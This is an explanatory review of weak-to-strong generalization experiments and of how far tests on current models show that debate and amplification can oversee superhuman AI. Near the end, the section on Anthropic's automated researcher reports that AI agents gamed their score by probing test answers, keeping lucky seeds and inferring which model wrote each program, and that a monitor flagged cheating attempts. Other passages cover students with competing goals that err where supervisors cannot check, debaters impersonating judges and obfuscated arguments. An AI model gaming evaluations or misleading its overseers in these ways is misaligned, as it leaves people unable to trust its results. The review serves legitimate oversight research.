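A side experiment with photographs gives exact accuracies for working out a PGR. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, supervised a much better vision model called DINO by training a simple classifier on top of it. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time, the student 64.2% and the ceiling 74.9%, so

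PGR = (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 / 18.3 ≈ 0.42

With a weaker version of DINO, the PGR was about 0.58.

### Results on language, chess and reward modelling

The language tasks came from 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. The researchers turned them into yes-or-no questions with roughly equal numbers of each answer, so guessing would score about 50%. Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors. PGR was above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors and far larger students, and often above 0.5 for the largest students. It rose with the size of either the supervisor or the student. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, later found consistent gains in openly available models on 21 language datasets.

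In chess, the models had to name the best next move in a puzzle. PGR could exceed 0.4 when the supervisor and student were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest supervisors, and for any given supervisor it fell as the student grew. The fall with student size is the more worrying trend, because the gap in ability between people and AI systems is likely to widen.

Some large student models did worse at chess than the same models with no fine-tuning. Pretraining had included many chess games, so the models could already play. In those cases, training on the weak labels suppressed an ability the model already had. PGR doesn't capture this, because it compares the student only with the supervisor and the ceiling.

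The third task was to predict which of two replies a person had preferred, using data from the training of ChatGPT. This is the job of the reward model in RLHF, and Collin Burns said in a talk just before publication that it arguably mattered more than the language tasks. PGR was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2, even when the supervisor and student were fairly close in size. The researchers did not establish why the results were so much worse than on the language tasks, but they raised the possibility that pretrained models have no ready-made concept of which reply a rater would prefer. They measured only how well the models predicted preferences, and did not use the predictions to train an assistant.

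| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | PGR as the student grows | Most successful extra method | Effect of that method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language | Above 0.2, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rises | Confidence loss | From about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 with the smallest supervisor and largest student |
| Chess | From near 0 to above 0.4 | Falls | Bootstrapping | Higher, especially for large students |
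| Reward modelling | About 0.1 | Stays low | Generative fine-tuning | Higher by about 0.1 to 0.2 |

The figure of nearly 0.8 is a median across the language datasets for one pairing of models. It doesn't describe chess or reward modelling.

### The auxiliary confidence loss

In plain fine-tuning, the student's target is the weak label, whether or not the label is right. Burns and colleagues added a term that rewards the student for keeping its own answer. A loss is the penalty that training tries to reduce, and theirs was

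L = (1 − α) × CE(f, w) + α × CE(f, h)

Here f is the probability the student gives to "yes", w is the probability the weak supervisor gives, and h is the student's own answer rounded to 1 or 0. CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that is smallest when a prediction matches its target. The weight α sets how much the student's own answer counts.

The formula is equivalent to training on a blended target, (1 − α)w + αh. Suppose the supervisor gives a sarcastic negative review an 80% probability of being positive, while the student gives it 10%. Plain fine-tuning pulls the student towards 80%. If α is 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.2, because h is the student's prediction rounded to 0 or 1, so the student can stay close to its own answer. When both models predict that a review is positive, the blended target is closer to 1 than the weak label is, and the student becomes more certain.

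The weight α starts at zero, so the student first learns from the weak labels what the question is. It then rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The researchers set the cut-off for rounding so that half of the answers in each batch counted as "yes". Setting it this way works only for questions with a few possible answers in known proportions, so the method as it stands can't be used to supervise open-ended work such as writing a program.

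On the language tasks, students trained this way copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, which supports the explanation for why the method helped. But the method made small students slightly worse, and when the student and supervisor were close in size, it sometimes helped little or did some harm. Burns estimated in the talk that it greatly improved results on about three quarters of the language tasks. In OpenAI's announcement, Burns and colleagues acknowledged that it still did not work on the ChatGPT preference data.

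Lang and colleagues found that the confidence loss could make the student worse on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. When GPT-2 supervised a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the supervisor was right 64.9% of the time and the student trained without the loss was right 65.9% of the time. Adding the loss lowered the student's accuracy to 62.2% and its PGR from 0.04 to −0.11. With a better supervisor, the loss raised PGR from 0.18 to 0.33. The loss strengthens whatever answers the student already favours, so it probably needs labels good enough to get the student mostly right first.

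### Smaller steps and familiar text

In bootstrapping, a small model labels data to train a slightly larger one, which then labels new data for the next, and so on up to the largest. Burns and colleagues tried this on chess with two intermediate models, and PGR improved most for the largest students. In early trials, they saw only small gains on language tasks and none on reward modelling. Bootstrapping should help most where PGR falls as the gap between supervisor and student widens, which was clearly true only of chess among the three tasks.

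For reward modelling, the researchers tried generative fine-tuning. Before training the student on weak labels, they trained it to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations, including the replies that people had ranked worst, but not the rankings. They wanted to make the relevant concepts more prominent in the model, much as training on online reviews gives a model a clear internal signal for whether a review is favourable.

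PGR rose by about 0.1 to 0.2, even though the ceiling model had received the same extra training. It reached about 0.3 to 0.4 when the researchers also used the true answers to stop training at the best moment, which nobody supervising a superhuman model could do. Some of the replies may have come from people or stronger models, which could have given the student extra help.

A supervisor could instead label only the questions it finds easy. The researchers tested this by fine-tuning models on correct answers to easy chess puzzles only. The models improved on somewhat harder puzzles, but on the hardest ones they did no better than models with no fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse. Correct labels on easy puzzles were therefore not enough to draw out the models' full ability on hard ones.

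### How much the students copied

The students picked up some of their supervisors' mistakes. When the gap between the models was large, accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before the student had finished its first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised PGR by about 0.15 compared with training to the end.

Larger students copied fewer of the weak supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, which is surprising because a larger model should be better able to fit any pattern in the labels. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble reproducing the errors of smaller models.

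The researchers then varied the type of error while holding the supervisor's accuracy constant. The student could average out random errors and do much better than its labels, but it hardly improved on the supervisor when the supervisor's answers were easy to predict. In the most extreme test, the researchers added the supervisor's verdict to the end of every question, so the student could simply copy it. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning, and from around 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss.

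Another test suggests that training on weak labels can make the right concept clearer in the student's internal activity, even when its answers don't fully reflect it. The test used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads an answer from that activity. Trained on true answers, a probe of the original model was right 72% of the time on average. The same kind of probe reached 78% after the model had trained on weak labels alone, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning on true answers. Because fitting the probe still required true answers, the result is evidence about what the student had learned but doesn't provide a way to supervise it.

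### Two differences from supervising superhuman AI

Burns and colleagues named two main ways in which their experiments differ from the problem they care about. The first is that human errors may be easier to copy than a small model's. Future models will probably have learned from a great deal of human writing and be very good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes. GPT-4 had no comparable training in predicting a GPT-2-level model. Human errors could instead be less regular and so harder to copy, but the researchers thought this difference was more likely to make their results too optimistic. The test with the added verdicts shows how much could be lost.

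The other difference from supervising a superhuman model is that the strong models had probably already seen people do the tasks. Simple science questions like those in one dataset almost certainly appeared in GPT-4's pretraining data, along with human answers. On many of the language tasks, prompting the largest models with five correctly answered examples worked about as well as fine-tuning them, so the knowledge was not hard to elicit. A superhuman model might know things that no person has written down, and weak labels may be much worse at eliciting that knowledge.

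The photograph experiment partly addresses this second concern. DINO had learned from images without labels, so it had never seen people classify them, and the students still recovered about half of the gap. But people can classify photographs, so the experiment provides little evidence about knowledge that no human has. The strong model must still have learned something relevant. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that students begin to outperform their supervisors only after enough pretraining.

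One reader of the paper questioned the analogy. In the experiment, copying the supervisor counts as a failure, but a superhuman model that learned people's preferences exactly as they expressed them might seem like a success. Copying is a failure only when people can't tell which behaviour would serve their aims. The reader thought that developers who knew their labels were close to random would stop collecting them and instruct the model to do what people want. That might work if a model trained to follow instructions on familiar tasks also followed them on tasks nobody can check, but this is also a hope about generalization, which developers would still need some way to test.

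### What the researchers promised and denied

OpenAI said in its announcement that a GPT-2-level model could "elicit most of GPT-4's capabilities". This refers to the results on language tasks with the confidence loss, which OpenAI said typically fell between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The larger hope in the paper was that weak supervision could one day produce reward models or safety classifiers that judge better than people can. Developers would use these to align the first AI system able to do alignment research, and that system would help align its more capable successors.

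The researchers did not claim to have such a method. None of their techniques worked in every setting, and Burns said in the talk that the confidence loss was "not meant to be sort of the final method". Burns thought that aligning GPT-4 as well as people can, using only GPT-2-level supervision, would be a huge milestone but would not solve alignment. The researchers also softened their main warning. The 2023 paper said that plain RLHF "will likely" scale poorly to superhuman models, while the 2024 conference version said that it "may".

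The larger plan also depends on assumptions that the experiments did not test. Burns and colleagues assumed that a pretrained model would not have long-term goals or deceive its trainers, and that the concepts drawn out of it would remain reliable when developers trained other systems against them. They also assumed that the first AI systems able to automate alignment research would be only moderately superhuman. They stressed that these assumptions might be false and that researchers should check them.

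An audience member at the talk asked how anyone could know that a model was generalizing as its supervisors intended without an answer key. Burns replied that researchers might look for other rules that fit the same labels. If those rules gave very different answers to new questions, as the two film review rules would on sarcastic reviews, nobody should trust the result. Burns mostly left developing this check to future work.

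## Later tests of weak-to-strong generalization

Burns and colleagues found in 2023 that strong models often outperform the weak models that label their training data, but they could explain this only informally. Theorists have since identified conditions that guarantee the strong student will outperform its weak teacher, and experimenters have found cases where it does worse. In April 2026, a team of AI agents at Anthropic, working with small models on one task, recovered nearly all of the performance gap between the weak teacher and a strong model trained on correct labels.

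### Why a student can beat its teacher

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a simple rule for tasks whose answers are numbers. They measured error as the average squared distance from the truth. The misfit is the average squared distance between the student's answers and the weak labels. Under the theorem's assumptions,

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

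so the student improves on its teacher by at least as much as it disagrees with the labels.

Suppose four molecules have solubility scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the strong model's pretraining has already spaced them evenly in the right order. Fine-tuning only has to find the straight line that turns each molecule's position into a score. The teacher mixes up neighbouring molecules, and the student fits the best straight line it can to those labels:

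| Molecule | True score | Weak label | Student's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 2 | 1.6 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2.2 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 2.8 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 3.4 |
| Average squared error | | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The misfit is 0.8, which equals the drop in error. No straight line can follow the zigzag in the labels, so the student smooths most of it away. If the teacher had scored every molecule one point too high, its error would still be 1.0, but a straight line would fit those labels perfectly, so the student would copy the mistake and not improve on the teacher.

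The theorem assumes that the student could represent the truth exactly and has enough labels to find the best fit. It also assumes that the student's possible answers form a convex set, meaning that any blend of two of them is also possible. On artificial data and three datasets of molecular properties, the gain was close to the misfit, but the assumptions held only roughly. For the best of eight students on one molecular dataset, the formula gave a maximum error of 0.90, but the actual error was 1.07. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the result to classification, the type of task used in most of the language experiments.

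A student's disagreement with its supervisor is a good sign only if the student has the better representation of the problem. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the two models' roles, the amount of disagreement, or misfit, measured how much accuracy the student had lost relative to its supervisor. The same thing happened without a swap when pretraining data was scarce, because the larger network then learned the worse representation. Without the right answers, one cannot tell from disagreement alone whether the student is more or less accurate than its supervisor.

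Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, showed how a student can learn something its teacher cannot. For example, a teacher might recognise dogs by their faces but not by their tails. It would correctly label pictures that show both, and from those the student could learn what a dog's tail looks like. The student could then correctly label pictures of tails alone, where the teacher can only guess. In a simplified model with plenty of data, the student reached almost no error while still disagreeing with many of the teacher's labels. When training continued until it matched every label, its accuracy fell back to about the teacher's level. This fits the 2023 finding that students often peak early in training.

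### What pretraining contributes

Yao and colleagues tested the role of pretraining by fine-tuning students from 154 pretraining checkpoints of one model and 317 of another. The students learned to predict which of two replies was more helpful or more harmless, using labels from a one-billion-parameter teacher. Students from roughly the first 15 checkpoints of one of the models, Pythia, failed to beat the teacher. Students from later checkpoints improved and then levelled off, and the researchers attribute the levelling off to the teacher's systematic errors.

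They also fitted linear probes to the pretrained models to measure how clearly the models' internal activity separated good replies from bad ones. The probes' accuracy predicted a student's success better than the usual measure of pretraining progress did. For one combination of model and dataset, it accounted for about 90% of the variation in students' success. Fitting the probes required true answers, as it had in 2023.

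In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) proved a related result for two-layer networks. They assumed that pretraining had narrowed down where a concept lies among the model's internal features, so the weak labels only had to pick out the exact direction. If pretraining has narrowed 10,000 dimensions to 100, the number of examples needed grows with 100^1.5, or 1,000, and does not depend on the original 10,000.

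Awano and Suzuki also proved that weak-to-strong training preserved the model's other abilities, while ordinary fine-tuning erased those that resembled the target. The two methods differed in how the training examples were chosen as well as in the source of the labels, so the weak labels may not explain the result. Awano and Suzuki tested the theory only on synthetic data.

Both accounts support the idea that weak labels bring out what a model has already learned. They assume that pretraining has brought the model close to the right concept, and the proofs guarantee nothing when it hasn't.

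### Unfamiliar data and shared mistakes

In the 2023 experiments, the teacher labelled the same kind of data it had trained on. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) tested a teacher that labelled a different kind of data in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*. They compare the problem to that of a radiologist who misreads scans from an unfamiliar machine. Their teacher learned from ordinary photographs, then labelled photographs from ImageNet-C, a benchmark with 19 kinds of image corruption. The student did worse than its teacher on 11 of the 19.

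They found similar trouble with wildlife photographs from new camera locations, medical images from new hospitals and satellite images from a different period. Plain weak-to-strong training averaged a PGR of 0.018 on these, compared with about 0.6 on ordinary photographs. This matters for the analogy with people because anyone supervising a superhuman system would often label unfamiliar material.

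The researchers' remedy, RAVEN, uses several weak models as teachers. The student first trains on examples they all agree about, then learns how much weight to give each of them. It usually gave the most weight to the most accurate teacher, although it never saw the true answers. Average PGR rose to 0.16 with three teachers and 0.19 with five or seven. The 55% improvement reported in the paper is relative to a simple average of three teachers, which had a PGR of 0.10. With five or seven teachers, accuracy averaged 53.2%, up from 46.8% with plain training but still far below the ceiling of 81.2%.

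Using several teachers helps most when they make different mistakes. If three teachers are each wrong 20% of the time, a majority vote is wrong only 10.4% of the time when their errors are independent, but still 20% of the time when they are wrong on the same questions. RAVEN's main tests used teachers that differed only in their random starting points, and Jeon and colleagues doubt that this captures the variety among human experts.

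Mistakes that the student shares with its teacher are also a problem, because the gain comes from questions on which the two disagree. Yao and colleagues cite a 2025 paper on this concern by Goel and others, *Great models think alike and this undermines AI oversight*. If human and AI mistakes also overlap, human supervisors would face the same difficulty.

### Students with a second goal

Weak-to-strong training may also fail when the student is rewarded for departing from its labels. In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) used a weak model to teach a strong one to prefer harmless replies, then repeated the training with a competing goal. One version rewarded the student for leaning towards the harmful reply, and another added examples of helpfulness to its training.

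They looked at questions that the student answered correctly without the competing goal and wrongly with it. A model counted as knowing an answer if, after training on true labels, it gave the right reply a probability of at least 75%. Their "deception score" is

score = new mistakes where the student knew the answer and the teacher didn't / all new mistakes

If the second goal causes 100 new mistakes and 30 are of this kind, the score is 0.3. These would be the hardest for a supervisor to notice. They appeared in every setting, and their share grew as the gap between teacher and student widened. Adding a model of intermediate size between the two reduced that share only somewhat.

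"Deception" is a strong word for this, because the score doesn't show that the student took account of what its teacher could see. Part of the trend may also be arithmetic. A more capable student knows more things that its teacher doesn't, so more of any scattered mistakes would fall in that region. Whatever the cause, a competing goal can do damage where the supervisor can't check, and developers always train commercial models for several goals at once.

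### Methods for getting more out of weak labels

One way to improve on plain training is to ignore weak labels that the student doesn't need. *Trust Functions* (2026) treats identifying the correct weak labels as the main challenge. Lang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether the student knows the answer to a question. If the predicted probability is above 80%, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise, it trains on the weak label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions.

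| Questions | Weak teacher | Plain training | Selective labels | Ceiling | PGR, plain to selective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Science (SciQ) | 83.8% | 88.1% | 90.6% | 93.4% | 0.45 to 0.71 |
| Short passages (BoolQ) | 78.9% | 80.9% | 83.4% | 89.9% | 0.18 to 0.41 |
| Common sense (CosmosQA) | 79.1% | 81.4% | 83.9% | 89.7% | 0.21 to 0.45 |

The gains were about 2.5 percentage points on each test. Most of the benefit came from the classifier; without it, PGR on the common-sense questions fell back to 0.21. With the much weaker GPT-2 as teacher, PGR on BoolQ rose only from 0.04 to 0.15. The classifier also needs training on questions with known answers, though these can come from other subjects. If it wrongly rates the student's answers to harder questions as reliable, training will reinforce the student's mistakes.

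*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) improves the teacher's examples instead. The method compares a small model before and after preference training, and generates responses from the words that this training made more likely. The large model learns from those responses, then learns to prefer them to its own. The average score on two tests of instruction following rose from 35.2 to 52.7 for a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 26.5 to 41.6 for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. When the larger Qwen model learned from the small one's output from before preference training, its score fell to 23.4.

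These are large improvements, but the teacher was weak mainly in the sense of being smaller. After ordinary preference training, the small Qwen model scored 37.8, already above the larger model's starting score. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also used a small teacher that started ahead of its student. It trained the student only on mathematics and raised its score on GPQA Diamond from 38.9 to 56.5, compared with the teacher's 51.8. Both methods show that a small specialist can improve a larger generalist, which is easier than supervising a model that is better at the task from the start. In the contrastive study, the benefit also shrank as the difference in size grew.

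Debate offers another way to improve the labels. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) had two assistant models argue for and against a proposed answer to a science question over several rounds. The weak model read their final explanations and labelled the answer, and the strong student trained on those labels. *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Lang, Huang and Li, also combined debate with weak-to-strong training and reported a benefit. Any such gain depends on the weak model judging a debate more accurately than it answers alone, and in the debate experiments the weakest judges often did no better with a debate than without one.

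### Nine agents and a PGR of 0.97

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen and colleagues at Anthropic had AI agents search for better methods. The teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people had preferred, and the final score was PGR on questions held back from training.

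Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, or 800 agent-hours in total. Each had its own workspace, and they shared findings and code. They reached a PGR of 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. The comparison favours the agents somewhat, because they worked many more hours and could invent methods, while the researchers only tuned existing ones.

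The agents did better when each began with a different, loosely worded suggestion, such as changing the weight given to different examples. Anthropic reports that without these suggestions the agents soon settled on similar ideas, though they still reached almost three times the human score. They also did worse when they had to follow a fixed workflow.

Many of the resulting methods relied on the student's existing knowledge to decide which labels to believe:

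- One looked for a pattern in the student's internal activity that gave consistent answers when the two replies changed places, then gave more weight to labels that agreed with it. It reached a PGR of 0.93.
- Another treated the teacher as an unreliable witness. It estimated how often the teacher was wrong on each kind of question and combined the labels with the student's own first impressions. It reached 0.78.
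- A third kept half of the examples, favouring those whose labels matched the labels of similar examples. It reached 0.75.

The researchers then tried the two best methods on new tasks, adjusting their settings but not their design. The better one had a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, about double the human result. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on code. It depended heavily on the student's initial predictions, which were less accurate for code.

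In the trial on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the method gained only half a point. Anthropic calls this method the agents' most effective, but according to the full account it was the unreliable-witness method, so the trial did not test the methods that scored above 0.9. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out the larger model's knowledge, because they only asked it to choose A or B without reasoning first.

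### How the agents gamed the score

The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some exploited this. Some changed their answer to a single test question and checked whether PGR went up, which meant the new answer was right. They used this to extract the answers to the five questions they were least sure about. One agent trained many copies of a model with different random starting points, kept the one that happened to score best, and used it to train the next generation.

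On the coding task, agents worked out which AI model had written each program and which models were usually right. They also ran the programs. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Capping submissions stopped the tricks only when the cap was very strict, such as ten submissions across hundreds of hours of work.

Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that cheated. But even the agents that did not cheat chose what to try next based on their test scores, so the 0.97 is probably somewhat inflated. The results on mathematics and code are better evidence, because the agents had not developed the two methods on those tasks.

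### What a PGR near 1 leaves open

*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) had reported a similar result before Anthropic, with a PGR of up to 100% on some models. The ceiling is also a modest standard for a four-billion-parameter model choosing between two replies, a task people can do themselves.

The greater difficulty is that the agents' search for the method relied on the true answers. The student never saw them, but every PGR score was calculated from an answer key, and no such key exists for the tasks that Burns and colleagues had in mind. A method found with a key could still help if it worked reliably on tasks it was not designed for. The researchers tried two methods on two new tasks. One worked on both, but the other failed on code, so a developer without an answer key could not have known which to trust.

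In a follow-up, Anthropic asked a weaker model to improve a much more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training to reduce failures such as deception and flattery in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap between the early version's benchmark score and a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5's best solution used just over 2,000 training examples.

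This is a more realistic test than the one with small models, and it shows that a weaker model can do useful alignment work on a stronger one. But Sonnet 5 also had benchmarks to measure its progress, so it did not supervise by its own judgment alone. A monitoring model found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 agent transcripts from the wider project.

Weak-to-strong training still usually falls well short of recovering the whole performance gap. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (September 2026) notes that recovery is typically partial and argues that most methods still train the student to match a target set by the teacher. Its own method uses the teacher's changes during training only to adjust the size of the student's learning steps, so that the student can go further than the teacher did.

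## What tests on current models can show about superhuman AI

Debate, amplification and weak-to-strong training are meant for AI systems whose work nobody can check unaided. Researchers can score an experiment only if they know the right answers, so they use questions that somebody can already answer and handicap the supervisor. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a late-2024 talk by one of the researchers behind the New York University debates, explains that they hope to infer that if debate raises a non-expert judge to an expert's level, debate with an expert judge should give reliable answers beyond that level.

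That last step works only if an expert facing a superhuman system is in much the same position as a non-expert facing a current model. The essay *all technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* argues that researchers are unlikely to learn how to align superhuman systems from experiments on weaker ones. It adds that researchers who can't test superhuman systems must also work out how to measure progress. Jan Leike, who helped to propose recursive reward modelling, concedes in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that nobody really knows how well the schemes work, and proposes building prototypes to find out.

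How much tests on current models can show depends on how far beyond human ability the methods need to work. Buhl and colleagues assume a system that is not extremely superhuman. Some leading supporters have said in forum discussions that they never expected debate or amplification to scale without limit, and one of them usually thinks about scaling only until AI makes human researchers obsolete. Tests on current models are better evidence about whether the methods will work up to that point than about whether they will work for unlimited superintelligence.

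### Four stand-ins for a gap in ability

Carro and colleagues compare the ways researchers have simulated a gap between judge and debater, and conclude that none reproduces the real gap.

| Stand-in | How it creates a gap | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden text | The debaters have read something the judge can't see | Arguments the judge could not follow even with the text |
| Limited time | A capable person gets minutes for a task that needs hours | Problems that more time would not solve |
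| Smaller judge | A weaker model judges a stronger one | Mistakes that are peculiar to people |
| Lay judge | A person judges a dispute in an unfamiliar field | Questions that are beyond every expert |

Researchers can close the first two gaps by giving the judge the text or more time. A superhuman system might instead use concepts that the judge lacks, and neither quotations nor extra time would supply them.

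A smaller judge is inexpensive to run, but *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* notes that its judge and debaters have similar designs and training data, while people supervising superhuman AI might fail in quite different ways. The paper defends its setup on the grounds that developers may well use each generation of models to judge the next, which would make a smaller judge close to the real arrangement. Developers would then need some other reason to trust the first judge in the series.

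Lay judges are probably the best of the four for testing debate, because they make human mistakes and may lack both knowledge and skill. The physics debates of 2019 and 2020 used them on problems that required reasoning. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, they judged statements that were difficult mostly because they involved unfamiliar facts, such as whether chemists have made mirror images of biological molecules. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no experts checked them.

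The size of the gap between judge and debaters matters as well as its kind. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best in an intermediate range, where the judge is weaker than the debaters but able to follow them. They call this tentative because they did not vary the gap directly, and their human judges benefited from debate despite presumably facing the largest gap. If they are right, debate would become less useful for supervising superhuman AI as the gap grew past that range. Researchers could look for the limit by varying the judge while keeping the debaters and questions fixed.

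### How supporters explain null results

Supporters have three main explanations for experiments in which debate did not help. The first is that the debaters were too weak. *Empirical Progress on Debate* says current models are not very good at debating or judging, and predicts that debate will need as much human feedback and investment as RLHF has received. The New York University results fit this explanation, since debate beat consultancy when skilled people argued but not when GPT-4 did.

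Another explanation is that nobody had trained the debaters to win. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues distinguish two uses of scalable oversight: training a model so that honesty is its best strategy, and catching a finished model when it says something false. If prompted debates don't help judges, that counts against using those models to catch false statements, but it is much weaker evidence about training for honesty.

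Supporters also argue that most test questions lack depth. In theory, debate helps because a judge can settle a huge question by checking one small part of it, but a short story or a competition problem has few parts to choose from. Google DeepMind's mathematics experiment had a related weakness because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, and flawed reasoning can still produce a right answer. Even after the critic found a flaw, the judge might have had to solve the whole problem. The DeepMind researchers say this removes some of the advantage that theory predicts.

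Supporters of amplification have a similar defence. One of them said Ought chose tasks where success would support a case for safety, but failure would not show that splitting up a problem doesn't work. One example was to have people solve the hardest exercise in a textbook they had not read, with each person working only briefly. This supporter did not expect a small group to manage that without additional tricks, and thought amplification might work even if no such demonstration ever succeeded.

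### Whether the schemes can fail a test

Critics say these explanations can excuse any failure. If debate doesn't help, supporters can say that the debaters were too weak, that the judge was too weak to follow them, or that the judge was so strong that there was no gap between judge and debaters. Critics of splitting tasks also complain that supporters ignore evidence from ordinary life. One reader dismissed trading real-world examples as an endless and uninteresting game. A critic replied that such examples provide far more evidence than new experiments, at far lower cost. The critic added that amplification needs most real problems to split well, so an endless supply of counterexamples would already refute it.

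The charge is partly right, since it is inconsistent to dismiss null results because the researchers only prompted the debaters, while citing positive results from prompted debaters as support for debate training. But the explanations can be tested. If debate failed because the debaters were untrained, then training should help, and in the DeepMind experiment it did help on mathematics.

Another result from that experiment counts against the first explanation. The researchers used the true answers to train Bob, the critic. Bob learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when rewarded for doing so, but made slow progress when rewarded for bringing the judge to the true verdict. So a critic can recognise the truth and still have trouble convincing the judge of it. The researchers suspect that the judge was too noisy or too hard to sway. The task was also harder than Bob's usual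 one, because Bob had to defend correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones.

Both sides could say beforehand which results would change their minds. Supporters should accept these as evidence against the schemes:

- Debate: developers train capable debaters on deep questions, before a judge who can check individual steps, and the model's answers are no more accurate than after training without an opponent.
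- Amplification: practised people with capable AI assistants still cannot reliably split problems that one expert could solve in a week.
- Weak-to-strong training: with the method fixed in advance, the share of the gap recovered keeps falling on most tasks as the gap widens.

If researchers choose a method without an answer key, and it works on new tasks at the first attempt and keeps working over several generations of models, critics should accept that as evidence in its favour. Tests of debate should include dishonest debaters who use arguments with deliberately hidden flaws. None of this would prove that a scheme is safe at an untested capability gap between supervisor and model. But a benefit that holds steady as that gap widens is much better evidence than a single success, and a shrinking benefit would be a clear warning.

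*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* comes close to this standard with its rule that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge and the judge checks the critic's claims. A few new pairs of models that met both conditions and still gained nothing from debate would refute the rule.

### Why positive results are also weak

Most positive results come from questions with known answers. Even when the models never see those answers, researchers can use them to improve their instructions, choose between methods and decide when to stop training. In Wen and colleagues' work at Anthropic, for example, AI agents used a score based on the answer key to choose what to try next. In the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Jacob Pfau argued that language models already transfer useful skills from checkable questions to less checkable ones. On this view, the important question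 is how much effort it takes to make that transfer more reliable through debate training. The published experiments don't settle this because they measured accuracy on questions with an answer key.

Many of the experiments also put little pressure on debaters to find tricks that work on the judge. Suppose a model would try some trick once in 10,000 arguments. A debater that picks the best of 16 drafts has less than a 0.2% chance of having that trick available. Reinforcement learning makes many more attempts and can make a rare trick more common each time it is rewarded. This is how impersonating the judge could become routine in DeepMind's training without an opponent. Carro and colleagues likewise caution that their debaters defended fixed statements, so the results show how debate performs on average, not when a trained debater can steer towards the judge's weak points.

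The most serious omission is obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater can find the flaw. Geoffrey Irving, lead author of the 2018 debate proposal, wrote in a 2025 comment under the prover-estimator post that later experiments on scalable oversight had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem". He added that, because they had not detected it, too little experimental work had gone into the details. The absence of obfuscated arguments from recent results is therefore weak evidence that they are rare.

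Beth Barnes, who led the physics debates, agreed. Barnes wanted well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and a standard of success much higher than a statistically significant lead over a baseline. Detecting a small lead takes many examples, so each one has to be cheap and shallow. Irving replied that the high standard had set Barnes's experiments apart from some later ones.

Judges in the New York University study were right in 84% of 154 human debates, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. If obfuscation had decided three debates in every hundred, the overall accuracy would not have revealed it. A small number of long debates can still be informative if judges get all of them right. Twenty correct verdicts out of 20 would show, with 95% confidence, that accuracy was above 86%, but showing that it was above 99% would take about 300 correct verdicts in a row.

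Researchers could test this better by planting a mistake in a long argument, hiding its location from both debaters, and checking whether judges can tell that argument from a sound one of the same length.

### Which assumptions researchers have tested

In the same discussion, Irving divided the safety of debate and amplification into two questions. The first is whether the outcome would be safe if people could examine every branch of the full argument, instead of only the disputed part, but got some judgments slightly wrong. The second is whether training produces a system that matches that outcome. Studies of human judges mainly help answer the first question, and training runs mainly help answer the second. No published experiment has trained strong debaters against human judges.

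In the table below, "tested" means experimenters created the situation the assumption describes on at least some tasks. "By proxy" means they replaced an important part of that situation with something easier.

| Scheme | Assumption | Status | Closest evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | An opponent's objection can help a judge catch mistakes | Tested | Stories, code and logic puzzles, with mixed results |
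| Debate | Training to win makes a model's own answers more accurate | By proxy | Mathematics problems with a smaller model as judge |
| Debate | People rarely misjudge the questions that trained debaters steer them to | Untested | Rhetoric that no opponent answered |
| Debate | Most important truths have arguments that survive small errors | Untested | Physics arguments that often seemed fragile |
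| Debate | Debaters don't avoid winning strategies during training | Untested | None |
| Amplification | A model can learn from its own team's answers if the splits are right | Tested | Five artificial tasks that a program split |
| Amplification | People can split hard questions | By proxy | Exam questions and film reviews |
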